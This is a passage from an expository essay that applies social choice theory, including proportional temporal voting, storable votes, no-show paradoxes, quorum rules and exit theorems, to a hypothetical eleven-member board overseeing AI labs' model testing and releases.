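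Chandak and colleagues also study Sequential Phragmén, which divides a "load" of 1 among the supporters of each winning option and favours members who have carried little so far. In the same series, the labs win the second, fifth and eighth decisions and either the tenth or eleventh, depending on how the board breaks a tie. This method seems more practical than equal shares for a standing body with no planned end date, because the board doesn't need to know how many decisions there will be.

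Proportionality can reduce the total number of times members get the outcome they want. On the eleven decisions, majority voting would satisfy seven members each time, for a total of 77. If the larger group instead wins seven decisions and the smaller group four, the total is 7 × 7 + 4 × 4 = 65, about 16 percent less. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, found that if every large, united group must win at least once, the worst-case loss fades as the series gets longer. If larger groups must win more often, the majority-style total can exceed the best proportional total by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of voters, even when the number of decisions grows in step with the number of voters.

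### Hiding a win

Rules that compensate members for losing a vote give them a reason to pretend to oppose proposals they support. Suppose all eleven members want the same form for reporting incidents. The four labs know that it will pass without them, so they vote against it. The whole deduction in voting weight then falls on the other seven members, and the labs lead them by 8 to 3 on the next question. If the labs had voted honestly, they would have trailed by 7 to 4.

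Borodin and Lueger (2026) point out in *Online Temporal Voting* that under equal shares and Sequential Phragmén, members can't get a better result in the current round by lying in that round, but they can still lie now to gain influence later. Lackner calls this the freerider effect and considers it inherent in guaranteeing fairness over time. Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that prevents it and also gives groups a meaningful proportional guarantee throughout the series, though nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible.

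Borodin and Lueger show that a rule called Serial Dictator, under which members take turns to decide, removes every reason to lie. It falls short of proportionality by no more than a fixed number of decisions, which matters less as the series gets longer. But if members know whose turn is next, they have a reason to fight over when each question is decided. A single lab could also get its way on a major question even if ten members disagreed. The freerider problem might be easier to live with than these problems, particularly if members have to explain their votes in public and would be embarrassed to oppose a form they had asked for.

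### Saving votes for what matters most

Unlike these rules, storable votes indirectly account for how much a decision matters to each member. In the version Casella proposed in *Storable votes* (2005), each committee member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it. The questions are yes-or-no, and the side with more votes wins. Casella had the European Union in mind, where a country might be willing to give up influence on other decisions to gain extra weight when a fundamental interest is at stake.

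Casella's simplest example has two voters and two equally important meetings. Each voter's preference is equally likely to have any strength between zero and some maximum. A voter should then use the first vote only when the preference is at least half the maximum. Storing votes this way raises each voter's expected benefit by an eighth. Both voters still gain if they set the cut-off a little too high or too low, so real members don't need to calculate it exactly. With more than two voters, storable votes can make members worse off on average, though Casella's results suggest that gains are likely with many voters or many meetings.

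Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, applied the idea to a minority that always loses. In their version, members have a regular vote on every question and a stock of bonus votes. Suppose the eleven-seat board has three questions to decide, and each member has two bonus votes:

- On the question they care about most, the labs use all their bonus votes and have 4 × 3 = 12 votes.
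- If the other seven members save their bonus votes for something else, they have only 7 votes, and the labs win.
- If each of the seven adds one bonus vote, they have 14 votes and the labs lose.

Storable votes therefore let the labs win when they care a lot and the majority doesn't. They don't guarantee the labs any number of wins, so they offer weaker protection than Perpetual Consensus or equal shares. But they also prevent the labs from winning a major decision just because it is their turn after a series of trivial ones.

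In laboratory experiments by Casella and colleagues, the minority won about as often as their theory predicted. Participants didn't always use the ideal number of votes, but they used more when they had more at stake. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey responses to simulate the effect of one bonus vote. When the minority had especially strong preferences, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, total welfare rose in 85 to 95 percent of cases.

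Members never have a reason to vote for the side they oppose, but deciding how many votes to use on each decision takes skill. Lackner objects that minorities have to do this well to get their fair share. That is a serious problem for ordinary voters, but less so for labs and regulators with professional staff. The independent experts might be at a disadvantage if they sit as individuals and have no one to plan their votes.

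### Fair share and the core

The simplest test of fairness over a series of decisions is whether the share of decisions a group likes is at least as large as its share of the members. The test doesn't define what it means for a group to like a decision. Suppose four labs are due four decisions out of eleven. Each time, two labs would accept option a or b, and the other two would accept a or c. The board picks b twice and c twice. If one lab's approval is enough for the group to like a decision, the labs get their share, even though each lab likes only two of the four decisions.

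The core is a stricter test. A series of decisions passes if no group could do better by controlling only its proportional share of them. The board's choices fail because the four labs could use their four decisions to choose option a every time, and each lab would then like four decisions instead of two. A series in which the majority wins every vote also fails, because the labs would like none of the decisions but could get four they like by controlling their share. A seven-to-four split between two united groups passes.

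Core outcomes don't always exist. Aziz and colleagues note that when voters rank candidates and must choose a fixed number of them, every possible choice may leave some group of voters able to do better. A core outcome always exists if members simply like or dislike each option and the board can divide the outcome as finely as it wants, as with money, time or chances in a lottery.

Haris Aziz, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin studied this case in *Fair Mixing* (2020). Suppose the board must divide its testing budget. The labs want hacking tests, the experts want biology tests, and the regulators would be happy with either biology or deception tests. Under the paper's "conditional utilitarian" rule, each member directs an equal part of the budget to the most popular of the options it likes. Hacking gets 4/11 of the money, and biology, which both the experts and the regulators like, gets 7/11.

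The Nash rule divides the budget to maximize the product of members' shares, where a member's share is the fraction of the budget that goes to options the member likes. In this example, it gives the same result. The Nash rule always selects an outcome in the core, but members can sometimes gain by lying about which options they like. The conditional utilitarian rule is strategy-proof and gives every group its fair share, but its results can fall outside the core.

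Both rules satisfy participation in a strong form. A member always does better by taking part than by staying away, unless it would have got everything it wanted anyway. If one regulator misses the vote on the budget, biology gets 6/10 of the money instead of 7/11, a drop from about 64 to 60 percent. The Nash rule has this property partly because adding a member's share to the product can never lead the rule to pick a division that the member likes less.

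This property is attractive to a body that worries about boycotts, but it depends on being able to divide the outcome. A board can divide a budget and give biology 64 percent of it, but it can't divide a decision about whether to release a model.

### Decisions too dangerous to take in turns

Suppose each of the eleven decisions is whether to release a model that has failed a test for skills useful in making biological weapons. The labs want to release every model, and the other seven members don't want to release any. Under Perpetual Consensus, the board would release four. If each release had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 19 percent. Withholding the other seven models would not make up for a disaster. Delay has drawbacks too, but the board can usually end it at its next meeting.

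Lackner accepts a version of this objection, noting that the emphasis on fairness to minorities may not suit high-stakes political decisions, especially when some views are extreme and harmful. Proportional vetoes don't solve the problem either. The regulators could block the most lenient option, but the labs could also block the strictest one, which may sometimes be the only safe choice.

The natural reply is to reserve such decisions for a separate rule. The charter could require nine of the eleven members to approve the release of any model that fails certain tests, and use Perpetual Consensus for everything else. Reserved votes shouldn't affect anyone's weight. Otherwise, the labs would gain influence over the next ordinary decision each time they lost a reserved vote, and the board would still be trading safety for other things.

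Reserving some decisions seems right in principle, but the groups would then dispute which ones to reserve. If a simple majority decides, the experts and regulators can reserve every important question and leave the labs a proportional share of the trivial ones. If the labs have to consent, they can block the reservation of dangerous matters. Even a list drawn up in good faith reduces the labs' share. If five of the eleven decisions are reserved and the labs lose them all, they win only about two of the other six, instead of four of the eleven.

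A charter could define reserved matters by measurable triggers, such as a score on a test of weapons skills, and let people outside the board decide what to add. Bachmann and colleagues similarly suggest that different stages of AI development in general may call for different weights for each group of stakeholders, and that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights. A citizens' panel like the one Ireland used might do this job reasonably well, since it depends partly on which risks the public will accept.

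The list would also have to cover the tests. If the benchmarks, passing scores and testers' budget remained ordinary decisions, the labs could use their four wins to weaken the tests, and dangerous models would pass without triggering the reserved rule.

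## Gaining by staying away from a vote

When the board adopts the Condorcet winner on the testing question, the four labs get a worse result by boycotting the vote together than by taking part, though under some other rules they get a better result by staying away.

### An instant runoff with two labs missing

An instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice, until one option has a majority. On the testing question, it eliminates 30 days first and eventually selects 90 days, the labs' worst outcome.

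Suppose two labs miss the meeting. Seven days then has two votes, so the board eliminates it first, and the votes of the two labs that did attend pass to 30 days. Thirty days then beats 90 days by 5 to 4. By not voting, the absent labs get their second choice instead of their last, which is an example of the no-show paradox. When they attended, their votes saved 7 days from elimination, so the board eliminated 30 days instead, the only option that could beat 90.

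The number of absentees matters. The table shows what happens if ties go to the longer period, with the median rule for comparison.

| Labs absent | First choices for 7, 30 and 90 days | Instant runoff | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 4 | 90 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 90 days | 90 days |
| 4 | 0, 3, 4 | 90 days | 90 days |

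The labs therefore have to agree on who stays away, which shouldn't be hard for four companies. One lab could also get 30 days by falsely ranking that option first, but it might have to explain that ballot later, which would be harder than explaining an absence.

### How often does this happen?

Researchers have rarely found the paradox in real elections. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) reports two documented cases in a database of 361 elections that includes American and Scottish ones.

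Simulations of voters whose preferences lie on a line give much higher figures. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) studies instant runoff, which it calls the single transferable vote. In one version of the model, the options are evenly spaced on a line, voters take random positions on it, and each voter prefers nearer options. A computer then looks for any group of voters who would all prefer the new winner if they stayed away together. Members of the group can have different rankings.

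With 100 voters, such a group existed in about 94 percent of simulated elections with eight options, 96 percent with nine and 98 percent with ten. A second version, which drew single-peaked rankings so that each option was equally likely to be a voter's favourite, gave almost the same results.

These figures are for electorates much larger than a board. With ten voters, the paradox was possible in 8 to 9 percent of elections with three options and 37 to 38 percent of those with ten options. The results also depend heavily on how the voters are spread out. When Mohsin made every single-peaked ranking equally likely, which puts more favourites in the middle, the figures for ten voters fell to about 3 percent with three options and 19 percent with ten. With 100 voters and three options, the paradox was no longer possible in any sampled election. An oversight board with large blocs at both ends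 is probably closer to the versions with high figures.

The percentages measure how often a suitable group exists, not how often its members would find each other. But voters may not need much information. In another test with five options ordered along the line, Mohsin looked at voters who like the second option best and the first option next. When three of them stayed away, they got a better result in 14 percent of cases, a worse one in about 1 percent, and the same one in the rest. Voters whose favourite was the middle option usually did worse when their absence had any effect. A lab that knows its views are near one end of the board's range could therefore guess that staying away is more likely to help than hurt, without predicting every ballot.

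### Why the median is safe

The median rule, which is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, also gives members no reason to stay away. If an even number of members attend, there are two middle numbers, and the charter has to fix in advance whether the lower or the higher one counts. Otherwise the chair could choose between them.

Suppose a lab wants a shorter testing period than the one the board would adopt with the lab present. There are two cases:

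- If attendance would have been odd, the result was the single middle number. Without the lab, the two middle numbers are that same number and the next one up.
- If attendance would have been even, the lab's number was no higher than the lower of the two middle numbers. Without the lab, the higher one becomes the median.

In both cases, the result either stays the same or rises further above what the lab wants. The same argument applies in reverse to a regulator who wants a longer period. It also applies to groups, because if several members who want a shorter period leave one after another, none of their departures lowers the result.

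Jennings and colleagues prove a more general result for questions answered on a scale. A strategy-proof rule satisfies participation if every value on the scale can win and the rule is consistent, which means that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same value, such as 30 days, they would also choose it together. Under such a rule, a member cannot get a better result by voting dishonestly or staying away than by voting honestly.

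The more cautious rule, which adopts the fourth-highest number and so gives 90 days on the eleven-seat board, also satisfies participation as long as at least four members vote. If a member whose number is below the result leaves, the result stays the same. If a member whose number is above the result leaves, it may fall but cannot rise.

Members also can't gain by staying away from these questions under other rules that always choose the Condorcet winner. If everyone who stays away prefers 7 days to 30, their absence only increases the lead that 30 days has over 7. Single-peaked preferences guarantee that some option is unbeaten among the members who remain. Since 7 days loses to 30, it isn't that option and can't win. This argument fails when the remaining members' preferences can form a cycle.

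### Moulin's theorem

Rival drafts of a rule often can't be ordered along a single dimension. For such questions, Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can conflict with participation. Some voting rules satisfy both properties when there are three options or fewer, but none does when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters.

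The dispute over auditing drafts shows the main step in the argument. Draft A beats B by 8 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 4, and C beats A by 7 to 4. Suppose a rule picks B. Four new members then join the board one at a time, all ranking B first, A second and C third. Under participation, B has to keep winning, because a newcomer whose arrival made B lose would have done better to stay away. But on the board of 15, A beats both B and C by 8 to 7, so a rule that respects Condorcet winners has to pick A. A rule that meets both conditions therefore can't pick B from the original eleven ballots.

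With three drafts, this reasoning still leaves A and C as possible winners. With four, similar chains of reasoning rule out every draft for some sets of ballots.

Participation is defined for one member at a time, but it also prevents groups with identical rankings from gaining by staying away. If two labs with the same ranking gain by staying away together, then when they leave one after the other, at least one departure must improve the result by that ranking. So a rule that satisfies participation would have prevented the two labs from gaining as they did under instant runoff.

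### Eleven voters or twelve

Moulin's proof used 25 voters and left open whether a rule with both properties could exist for a smaller board. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed that, with four options, such a rule exists for up to 11 voters but not for 12 or more.

They used a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. For each possible set of ballots, four variables record which of the four options wins. The conditions require exactly one of these variables to be true and any Condorcet winner to win. They also link each set of ballots to every set with one more voter, requiring that the added voter like the new result at least as much as the old one. Any solution the solver finds is a voting rule that meets all the conditions, and if there is no solution, no such rule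 exists.

Listing every set of ballots was impractical, since seven voters already require more than 400 billion variables. Brandt, Geist and Peters therefore started with rules that use only the head-to-head margins between options. Many sets of ballots produce the same margins, so this restriction made the problem much smaller. Even so, the problem for 15 voters had 50 million variables and two billion conditions, and the solver took 50 minutes to process it.

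This shortcut could have missed rules that use more than the margins. When the solver found a contradiction for 12 voters, the researchers extracted a small set of contradictory conditions. They used the ballots in that set to guide a search over full rankings, which led to a proof that covers every rule and is short enough to check by hand. The proof starts from a collection of ballots that stays the same when the first option is swapped with the fourth and the second with the third. Because of this symmetry, ruling out two of the four possible winners also rules out the other two.

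An eleven-seat board choosing among four drafts is thus just within the limit, and a twelfth seat would put it over. FINRA's board, with 22 seats, is well over. This seems a poor reason to keep a board small, because the theorem shows only that some combination of rankings must produce the paradox on a larger board, not that such rankings are common.

The rule that the solver found for 11 voters is also hard to use. It is a 28-megabyte table with 1,204,215 rows, one for each set of margins, and Brandt, Geist and Peters know of no shorter description. A board could run it on a laptop, but could only explain to a lab why draft C had won by pointing to a row. The table also doesn't cover five options. The researchers couldn't check whether the limit is lower than 12 voters with five options, because the number of possible rankings rises from 24 to 120.

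More familiar rules fail participation with fewer voters. The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. With four options, it fails participation with seven or more voters, however the board breaks ties. The Kemeny rule chooses the top option in the ranking that agrees most with the members' pairwise preferences, and it fails with only four voters.

### Keeping the list to three

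This problem is much easier to avoid with three options. Moulin showed that maximin with a fixed tie-break then satisfies participation for any number of voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, proved that any rule that respects Condorcet winners, satisfies participation and gives the same result when every ballot is doubled must choose among the maximin winners.

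In the auditing dispute, A and C each have a worst defeat of three votes and B has one of five, so maximin leaves A and C tied. A refinement called leximin compares their next-worst results. A's is a win by five votes and C's is a win by three, so A wins. Leximin also satisfies participation with three options, with a fixed order to settle any remaining ties. A charter can state the rule in two sentences.

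The board could therefore limit each final vote to three drafts. However, someone would then have to choose the three, and members might have reasons to lie or stay away at that stage instead. Limiting each group to one draft would avoid a preliminary vote and also keep out near-copies.

### What scoring rules give up

The Borda count satisfies participation for any number of options and voters. Suppose draft X would win without one member's vote, but draft Y wins with it. Y was behind X, or tied with it and losing the tie-break, so the member's ballot must have given Y more points than X. An honest member gives more points to the draft it prefers, so the member is better off for having voted. The same reasoning works for plurality and any other rule that adds up fixed points for each place, as long as the tie-break is fixed.

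If two labs stay away from a Borda count on the testing question, 30 days still wins, by 12 points to 11 for 90 days. If all four stay away, 90 days wins by 11 to 10, which is worse for the labs. An instant runoff fails the test because it recounts the ballots after each elimination, so one ballot can change which options remain to receive other members' votes.

The drawback of the Borda count is that it can reject a Condorcet winner, even one that a majority ranks first. If seven of eleven members rank three drafts A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, then B wins with 15 points to A's 14. It would be hard to persuade the seven members who ranked A first that B should become the rule.

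Weakening participation doesn't remove the conflict entirely. In *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, Holliday (2026) considers a weaker property, positive involvement, which requires that a winning option still win when a new voter who likes it best joins. Instant runoff satisfies this, since an extra first-choice vote for the winner doesn't change the order in which the other options drop out. It fails differently on the testing question, where the labs' arrival helps the option they like least.

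Holliday proves that no rule can combine positive involvement with three other properties. The rule must always elect a Condorcet winner, never elect an option that loses every head-to-head vote, and allow a single extra voter to break any tie in favour of any of the tied options. Well-known rules each give up a different one of the four properties:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Borda count | Always electing the Condorcet winner |
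| Maximin | Never electing an option that loses every head-to-head vote |
| Ranked Pairs | Positive involvement |
| Split Cycle | Ties that one extra voter can always break |

The proof uses five options and up to 261 voters, so it doesn't settle what is possible for a board of eleven. With three options, maximin has all four properties. With more than three, the choice depends partly on which failure would embarrass the board most. An oversight body that expects boycotts might accept the Borda count's faults, although that method also rewards members who falsely rank a strong rival last.

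### Blocking a decision by breaking the quorum

On a yes-or-no question, majority voting alone gives members no reason to stay away. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count, can give them one.

Suppose the existing rule requires 7 days of testing, and the board votes on raising it to 30. The seven experts and regulators are in favour and the four labs are against. A decision needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum of eight members. If the labs attend and vote no, the motion passes by 7 to 4. If they stay away, only seven members are present, so the vote doesn't count and the 7-day rule remains.

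With n members and a quorum of q, any n − q + 1 members can stop the board from deciding anything by staying away. On the eleven-seat board, a quorum of eight gives this power to any four members, and a quorum of nine gives it to any three, so the experts could also use it. Breaking a quorum of six takes six absentees, who could defeat the motion by voting anyway. But the labs can still gain by leaving if two of the motion's supporters are ill, because the motion would pass by 5 to 4 if the labs stayed, and their leaving reduces attendance to five, which is too few for a quorum.

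How easily members can obstruct a vote also depends on how the charter defines a quorum. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) distinguishes a minimum number of members present from a minimum number who vote. Counting votes makes obstruction easier, because the labs can attend, argue against the motion and then block it by refusing to vote, whereas they would have to leave the room to block it if the quorum counted everyone present.

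A quorum can even undo the median's protection. Suppose the board sets the testing period by the median, but the charter imposes 90 days as a precaution whenever fewer than eight members vote. If everyone votes, the result is 30 days. If the four regulators, who want 90 days, stay away, only seven members vote and the result is 90 days. The rule is still strategy-proof for any fixed group of voters, but it fails participation. Jennings and colleagues show that, under participation, replacing an absence with a vote for the top of the scale must never lower the result. Here, replacing the four absences with votes for 90 days lowers it from 90 to 30.

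Trying to break a quorum can also backfire. Suppose six members oppose a motion, five support it, and the quorum is six. The opponents would win if everyone voted. But if five of them stay away to break the quorum and the sixth attends by mistake, six members are present and the motion passes by 5 to 1. Maniquet and Morelli (2015), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, model referendums with uncertain turnout and find that a minimum turnout can lead to an outcome the designer of the vote would not want, either by preserving the status quo or by letting a reform pass.

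### Counting yes votes instead

Maniquet and Morelli recommend an approval quorum, which sets a minimum number of votes in favour instead of a minimum turnout. They show that it avoids both errors in their model. It also performs better than a turnout requirement even when the designer wants the results that the turnout requirement was meant to produce.

The eleven-seat board's charter could require six yes votes to pass a motion, no matter how many members attend. The next table applies this rule and three others to the motion for 30 days, which seven members support and the four labs oppose.

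| Rule | Everyone attends | Labs stay away | Two supporters are ill | Two supporters are ill and labs stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, eight present | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Majority of votes cast, six present | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Six yes votes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Majority of votes cast, no quorum | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

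With an approval quorum or no quorum, the labs never gain by staying away. But under an approval quorum, a supporter who is too ill to vote counts as an opponent. A vacant seat also counts as a vote against, so a government could obstruct the board by not appointing its regulators. The charter could reduce these problems by allowing remote votes, letting members name a substitute, and basing the required number of yes votes on filled seats.

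An approval quorum doesn't make opponents attend. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) compares the two systems in a model where voting is burdensome and supporters of the status quo may stay away strategically. On the eleven-seat board, if a motion needs six yes votes to pass, voting no has the same effect on the result as staying away. The labs might still attend to persuade others, but the board may need a separate attendance rule if it wants their objections on record.

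Requiring six yes votes also has a simple justification. If a motion's lead among those present is larger than the number of absentees, the absentees could not have defeated it. In symbols, with Y yes votes, N no votes and n members, the condition is

Y − N > n − Y − N

which simplifies to Y > n/2. A majority of the whole membership is therefore exactly what the board needs to be sure that missing votes wouldn't have changed the result. When the labs boycott the motion for 30 days, the lead is seven and only four members are missing, so a quorum of eight protects nobody.

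Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, ask when it makes sense to decide with less certainty than this. In their model, votes arrive over time and delay is a disadvantage. Under the best rule, the lead needed to end voting depends on how many people have voted and how much time is left, and at the deadline any lead is enough. They tested a version of this rule on votes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to run it. With a 2 percent error tolerance, the median referendum would have ended on day 11 of a 28-day voting period, and fewer than 2 percent of decisions would have differed from the existing system's outcome at the deadline.

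The model assumes that when people vote has nothing to do with how they vote. That is reasonable for thousands of token holders but not during a boycott, when the missing votes all come from one side. A board could still borrow the deadline by keeping each vote open for a week. It could accept a motion immediately if it has six yes votes, and otherwise decide by a majority of the votes cast when the week ends. Members who stayed away could then delay a decision by a few days but not block it. However, three members could pass a rule in August while the other eight were on holiday, so the charter would need a notice period and perhaps a minimum of four yes votes.

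A quorum for each group would ensure that the board can't regulate labs without any labs in the room. But if the charter required at least two labs to be present, any three labs could stop all business by staying away, including votes that have little to do with them. The board could instead guarantee each group notice, documents and time to speak, and then hold the vote whether or not the group used them.

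## What social choice theory proves about leaving

A member who leaves the body, unlike one who boycotts a vote, no longer has to live with the result. If members can leave, the voting rule therefore has to make honest voting safe and also produce results that members prefer to quitting. Dolors Berga, Gustavo Bergantiños, Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme, economists at universities in Spain and Argentina, proved most of the theorems on this problem. Their results are mostly discouraging, and they depend on an assumption that fits a club better than an AI oversight body.

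### Founders who may leave

In the basic model, which Berga and colleagues set out in 2004, the founders of a society choose which candidates to admit, and a founder who dislikes the result can then leave. Because the candidates have no say, the model also applies to proposals, such as a political party's positions on abortion and the death penalty or a board's yes-or-no rules for labs. The outcome includes both which proposals pass and which founders remain.

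The model makes three main assumptions about what founders want:

- A founder who has left doesn't care what the others adopt or who is still there.
- Preferences are separable, for colleagues as well as for measures.
- If the society adopts nothing, every founder would rather stay than leave.

The rule must be strategy-proof and meet three other conditions. Internal stability means no founder who remains would rather leave. External stability means no founder who has left would rather come back. Founders' sovereignty means a measure must pass if every founder likes it and fail if every founder dislikes it.

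Berga and colleagues prove that only one rule does all this. It adopts exactly the measures that every founder likes, and nobody ever leaves. If N is the set of founders and Gᵢ is the set of measures that founder i likes, the result is always

N ∪ (G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ)

Every founder can therefore veto every measure. Berga and colleagues note that NATO and regional free trade associations generally seem to require unanimous or nearly unanimous consent to admit a member.

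### Three rules before the board

Suppose the eleven-seat board votes on the three yes-or-no questions from earlier: 72-hour incident reporting, publication of test results, and outside inspection of model weights. Each member gets 5 points for belonging to the board and 0 for leaving, and each measure adds or subtracts the points shown.

| Members | Incident reporting | Publication | Weight inspection |
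|---|---|---|---|
| Labs 1 and 2 | +1 | +1 | −9 |
| Labs 3 and 4 | +1 | −1 | −9 |
| Experts and regulators | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Members in favour | 11 | 9 | 7 |

With a quota of 6, all three measures pass. Labs 1 and 2 get −2 points and labs 3 and 4 get −4, so all four leave and the auditors have no lab to inspect. Under the unanimous rule, only incident reporting passes, so each lab gets 6 points and stays.

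The unanimous rule looks too strict here, because publication could also pass without driving anyone out. Labs 3 and 4 would still have 5 points. But if the board adopted every measure with a majority unless some member would leave over it, lab 3 could block publication by falsely claiming that it would leave. Letting members block measures by threatening to leave rewards false threats, and the theorem shows that no rule avoids this problem while meeting all the other conditions.

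### Why only unanimity works

The proof first shows that nobody leaves. Suppose all the founders like the same measures. By sovereignty, exactly these measures pass, which is at least as good for everyone as adopting nothing. Every founder would have stayed in that case, so a single founder left outside would want to come back, and external stability rules this out. A longer argument rules out more than one founder leaving.

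Suppose the founders disagree, and the rule leaves out a founder who likes at least one measure. That founder could claim that all the measures they like are intolerable. The proof takes cases in order of the total number of likes reported, so it has already shown that everyone stays when this founder reports fewer. By internal stability, the result must then be acceptable to the founder under the exaggerated report, and therefore under the honest one too, so the founder has gained by lying.

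For a founder who likes none of the measures, the proof relies instead on a colleague's incentives. If some report by the colleague would make the rule exclude the founder, a colleague who wanted above all to be rid of the founder could submit that report even if it were false.

Once everyone stays, the earlier theorem on voting by committees applies, and each measure must have its own list of winning coalitions. Suppose the seven experts and regulators could pass weight inspection without the labs. If a lab found inspection intolerable, the seven would still pass it, and the lab would remain on the board even though it would rather leave. That violates internal stability. The same argument rules out any winning coalition that is missing even one member.

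This last step assumes that any member might find any measure intolerable. If a board knew that nobody would leave over certain measures, or over any combination of them, it could decide those by majority without losing a member. A charter might therefore require unanimity on a few subjects, such as access to model weights, and a quota of 6 on the rest. The drafters would have to choose the subjects that require unanimity before the votes, and on evidence other than members' threats to leave, because otherwise lab 3 would say that publication should be one of them.

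### What each condition contributes

If the rule only has to be externally stable, the board can again use a quota of 6 for every measure. All members stay on the list, including labs that want to leave. This describes a body with compulsory membership fairly well, and exit isn't a concern for such a body.

Dropping external stability helps much less. Under voting by committees, internal stability alone still requires unanimity for every measure. Only the rules for keeping members become more flexible. With four or more founders, one possibility is that each founder needs everyone's support to remain, so any colleague can remove it. The other is that each founder either decides alone whether to stay or needs the support of at least one colleague. A lab could then lose its seat against its will, but it could still veto weight inspection while it remained a member. Berga and colleagues prove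 both results only for voting by committees and conjecture that they hold more widely.

A board that gives up strategy-proofness can make deals. Suppose that with publication, each lab loses 1 point and everyone else gains 3, while with quicker repeat tests for models that have already passed, each lab gains 3 points and everyone else loses 1. Both proposals fail under the unanimous rule, although every member would gain 2 points if both passed. Berga and colleagues describe a stable rule that could adopt the pair. Under this rule, one founder chooses among all the packages that every founder likes at least as much as the unanimous one. Members may gain by misreporting their preferences, but a board that knows its members well might accept this to get better packages.

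The assumption that nobody wants to leave at the start also matters. Suppose three labs might form a body, and each would be willing to belong alone. Each likes one of the other labs and can't stand the third: lab 1 likes lab 3, lab 2 likes lab 1, and lab 3 likes lab 2. If lab 1 is alone, lab 2 joins it and lab 1 leaves. Lab 3 then joins lab 2, and lab 2 leaves. Lab 1 joins lab 3, lab 3 leaves, and the cycle repeats. Berga and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that even full membership can be unstable, so no set of members is stable and no voting rule can produce one.

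### Choosing the outcome and the members together

In that model, each founder considers a measure good or bad whatever else passes. *On societies choosing social outcomes, and their memberships* (Bergantiños, Massó and Neme, 2017) removes this restriction. In its model, a society chooses one outcome from a list of at least three, such as the three auditing drafts, and also decides who remains. Members may rank the combinations of outcome and membership that include them in any order, but they are still indifferent among those that exclude them.

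The paper looks for rules that meet three conditions:

- Strategy-proofness covers the whole result, so a member can't gain by lying about the drafts, its colleagues or its wish to leave.
- Unanimity means that if some combination of draft and membership is among every member's favourites, the rule picks such a combination.
- Outsider independence means that if a member is outside both before and after it changes its report, the change doesn't affect the result.

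Only serial dictatorships meet all three. Suppose lab 1 comes first in the order and its favourite combination is draft A with all eleven members. The rule selects that combination, even if the regulators would rather resign than work under draft A. If lab 1 would rather leave whatever happens, it is indifferent among the combinations without it, and the second member picks from those. If everyone wants to leave, the rule selects a fixed default.

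The proof applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to each group of members separately. Suppose the members of a group want to be together without anyone else, and all the other members want to be outside. The only open question is which draft the group gets, and its members can rank the drafts in any way. The theorem then implies that one member of the group must be its dictator. The proof then shows that this dictator still gets its favourite result when the other members of the group have different preferences about who stays. The dictator of the whole board comes first in the order, the dictator of the board without that member comes second, and so on.

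Outsider independence keeps the order of choosing fixed. Without it, a departing lab's report could determine whether an expert or a regulator chose next. The lab would neither gain nor lose from this, so the rule could still be strategy-proof.

A serial dictator can keep some members in and others out against their will. Bergantiños and colleagues therefore find strategy-proofness incompatible with voluntary membership in this setting. The 2004 theorem avoids this conflict because it allows fewer kinds of preferences. A board deciding separate yes-or-no measures can at least use unanimity, but a board choosing among rival drafts, with unrestricted preferences about drafts and colleagues, has no rule that meets both conditions.

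Placing the options on a scale helps somewhat, but less than when nobody can leave. According to the 2017 paper, Matthew Jackson and Antonio Nicolò studied members with single-peaked preferences who also care how many others take part. Roughly, their strategy-proof and efficient rules fix the number of members in advance and then use a version of the median. David Cantala studied members who don't care who else takes part and can opt out if they find the level unacceptable. He found that only the two extreme versions of the median stay strategy-proof. On the eleven-seat board, one would choose the shortest testing period that anyone named, and the other would choose the longest.

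### When everyone knows what the members want

Labs and regulators that have negotiated for months may know one another's preferences well. Bergantiños, Massó and Neme (2018), in *On Societies Choosing Social Outcomes, and their Memberships*, assume that members have this knowledge, which makes strategy-proofness unnecessary. They instead require rules to be internally stable and consistent. A rule is consistent if the members who remain would get the same result by applying it again among themselves.

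The ordinary median isn't consistent. If the labs would resign over a 30-day test, the median gives 30 days while they are members and 90 days after they leave.

A modified form of approval voting can meet both conditions. Each option combines an outcome with a list of members, and it is eligible only if everyone on the list would rather accept it than leave. Members approve every eligible option that includes them, and the option with the most approvals wins. The result is efficient, meaning that no other option would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The rule also treats all outcomes alike.

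Everyone on an eligible list approves it and nobody else does, so in practice this rule selects the largest group that will stay together under a single outcome. Suppose the labs would accept 7 or 30 days but not 90, and the other members would accept 30 or 90 but not 7. The board adopts 30 days because that keeps all eleven members, while 90 days would keep seven and 7 days would keep four.

The rule is much less useful when members would accept several outcomes. If everyone would accept all three periods, each gets eleven approvals and a tie-break decides the outcome. In the paper's version, a fixed order selects one member, who chooses among the tied outcomes. The board then gets 30 days if that member is an expert and 7 if it is a lab.

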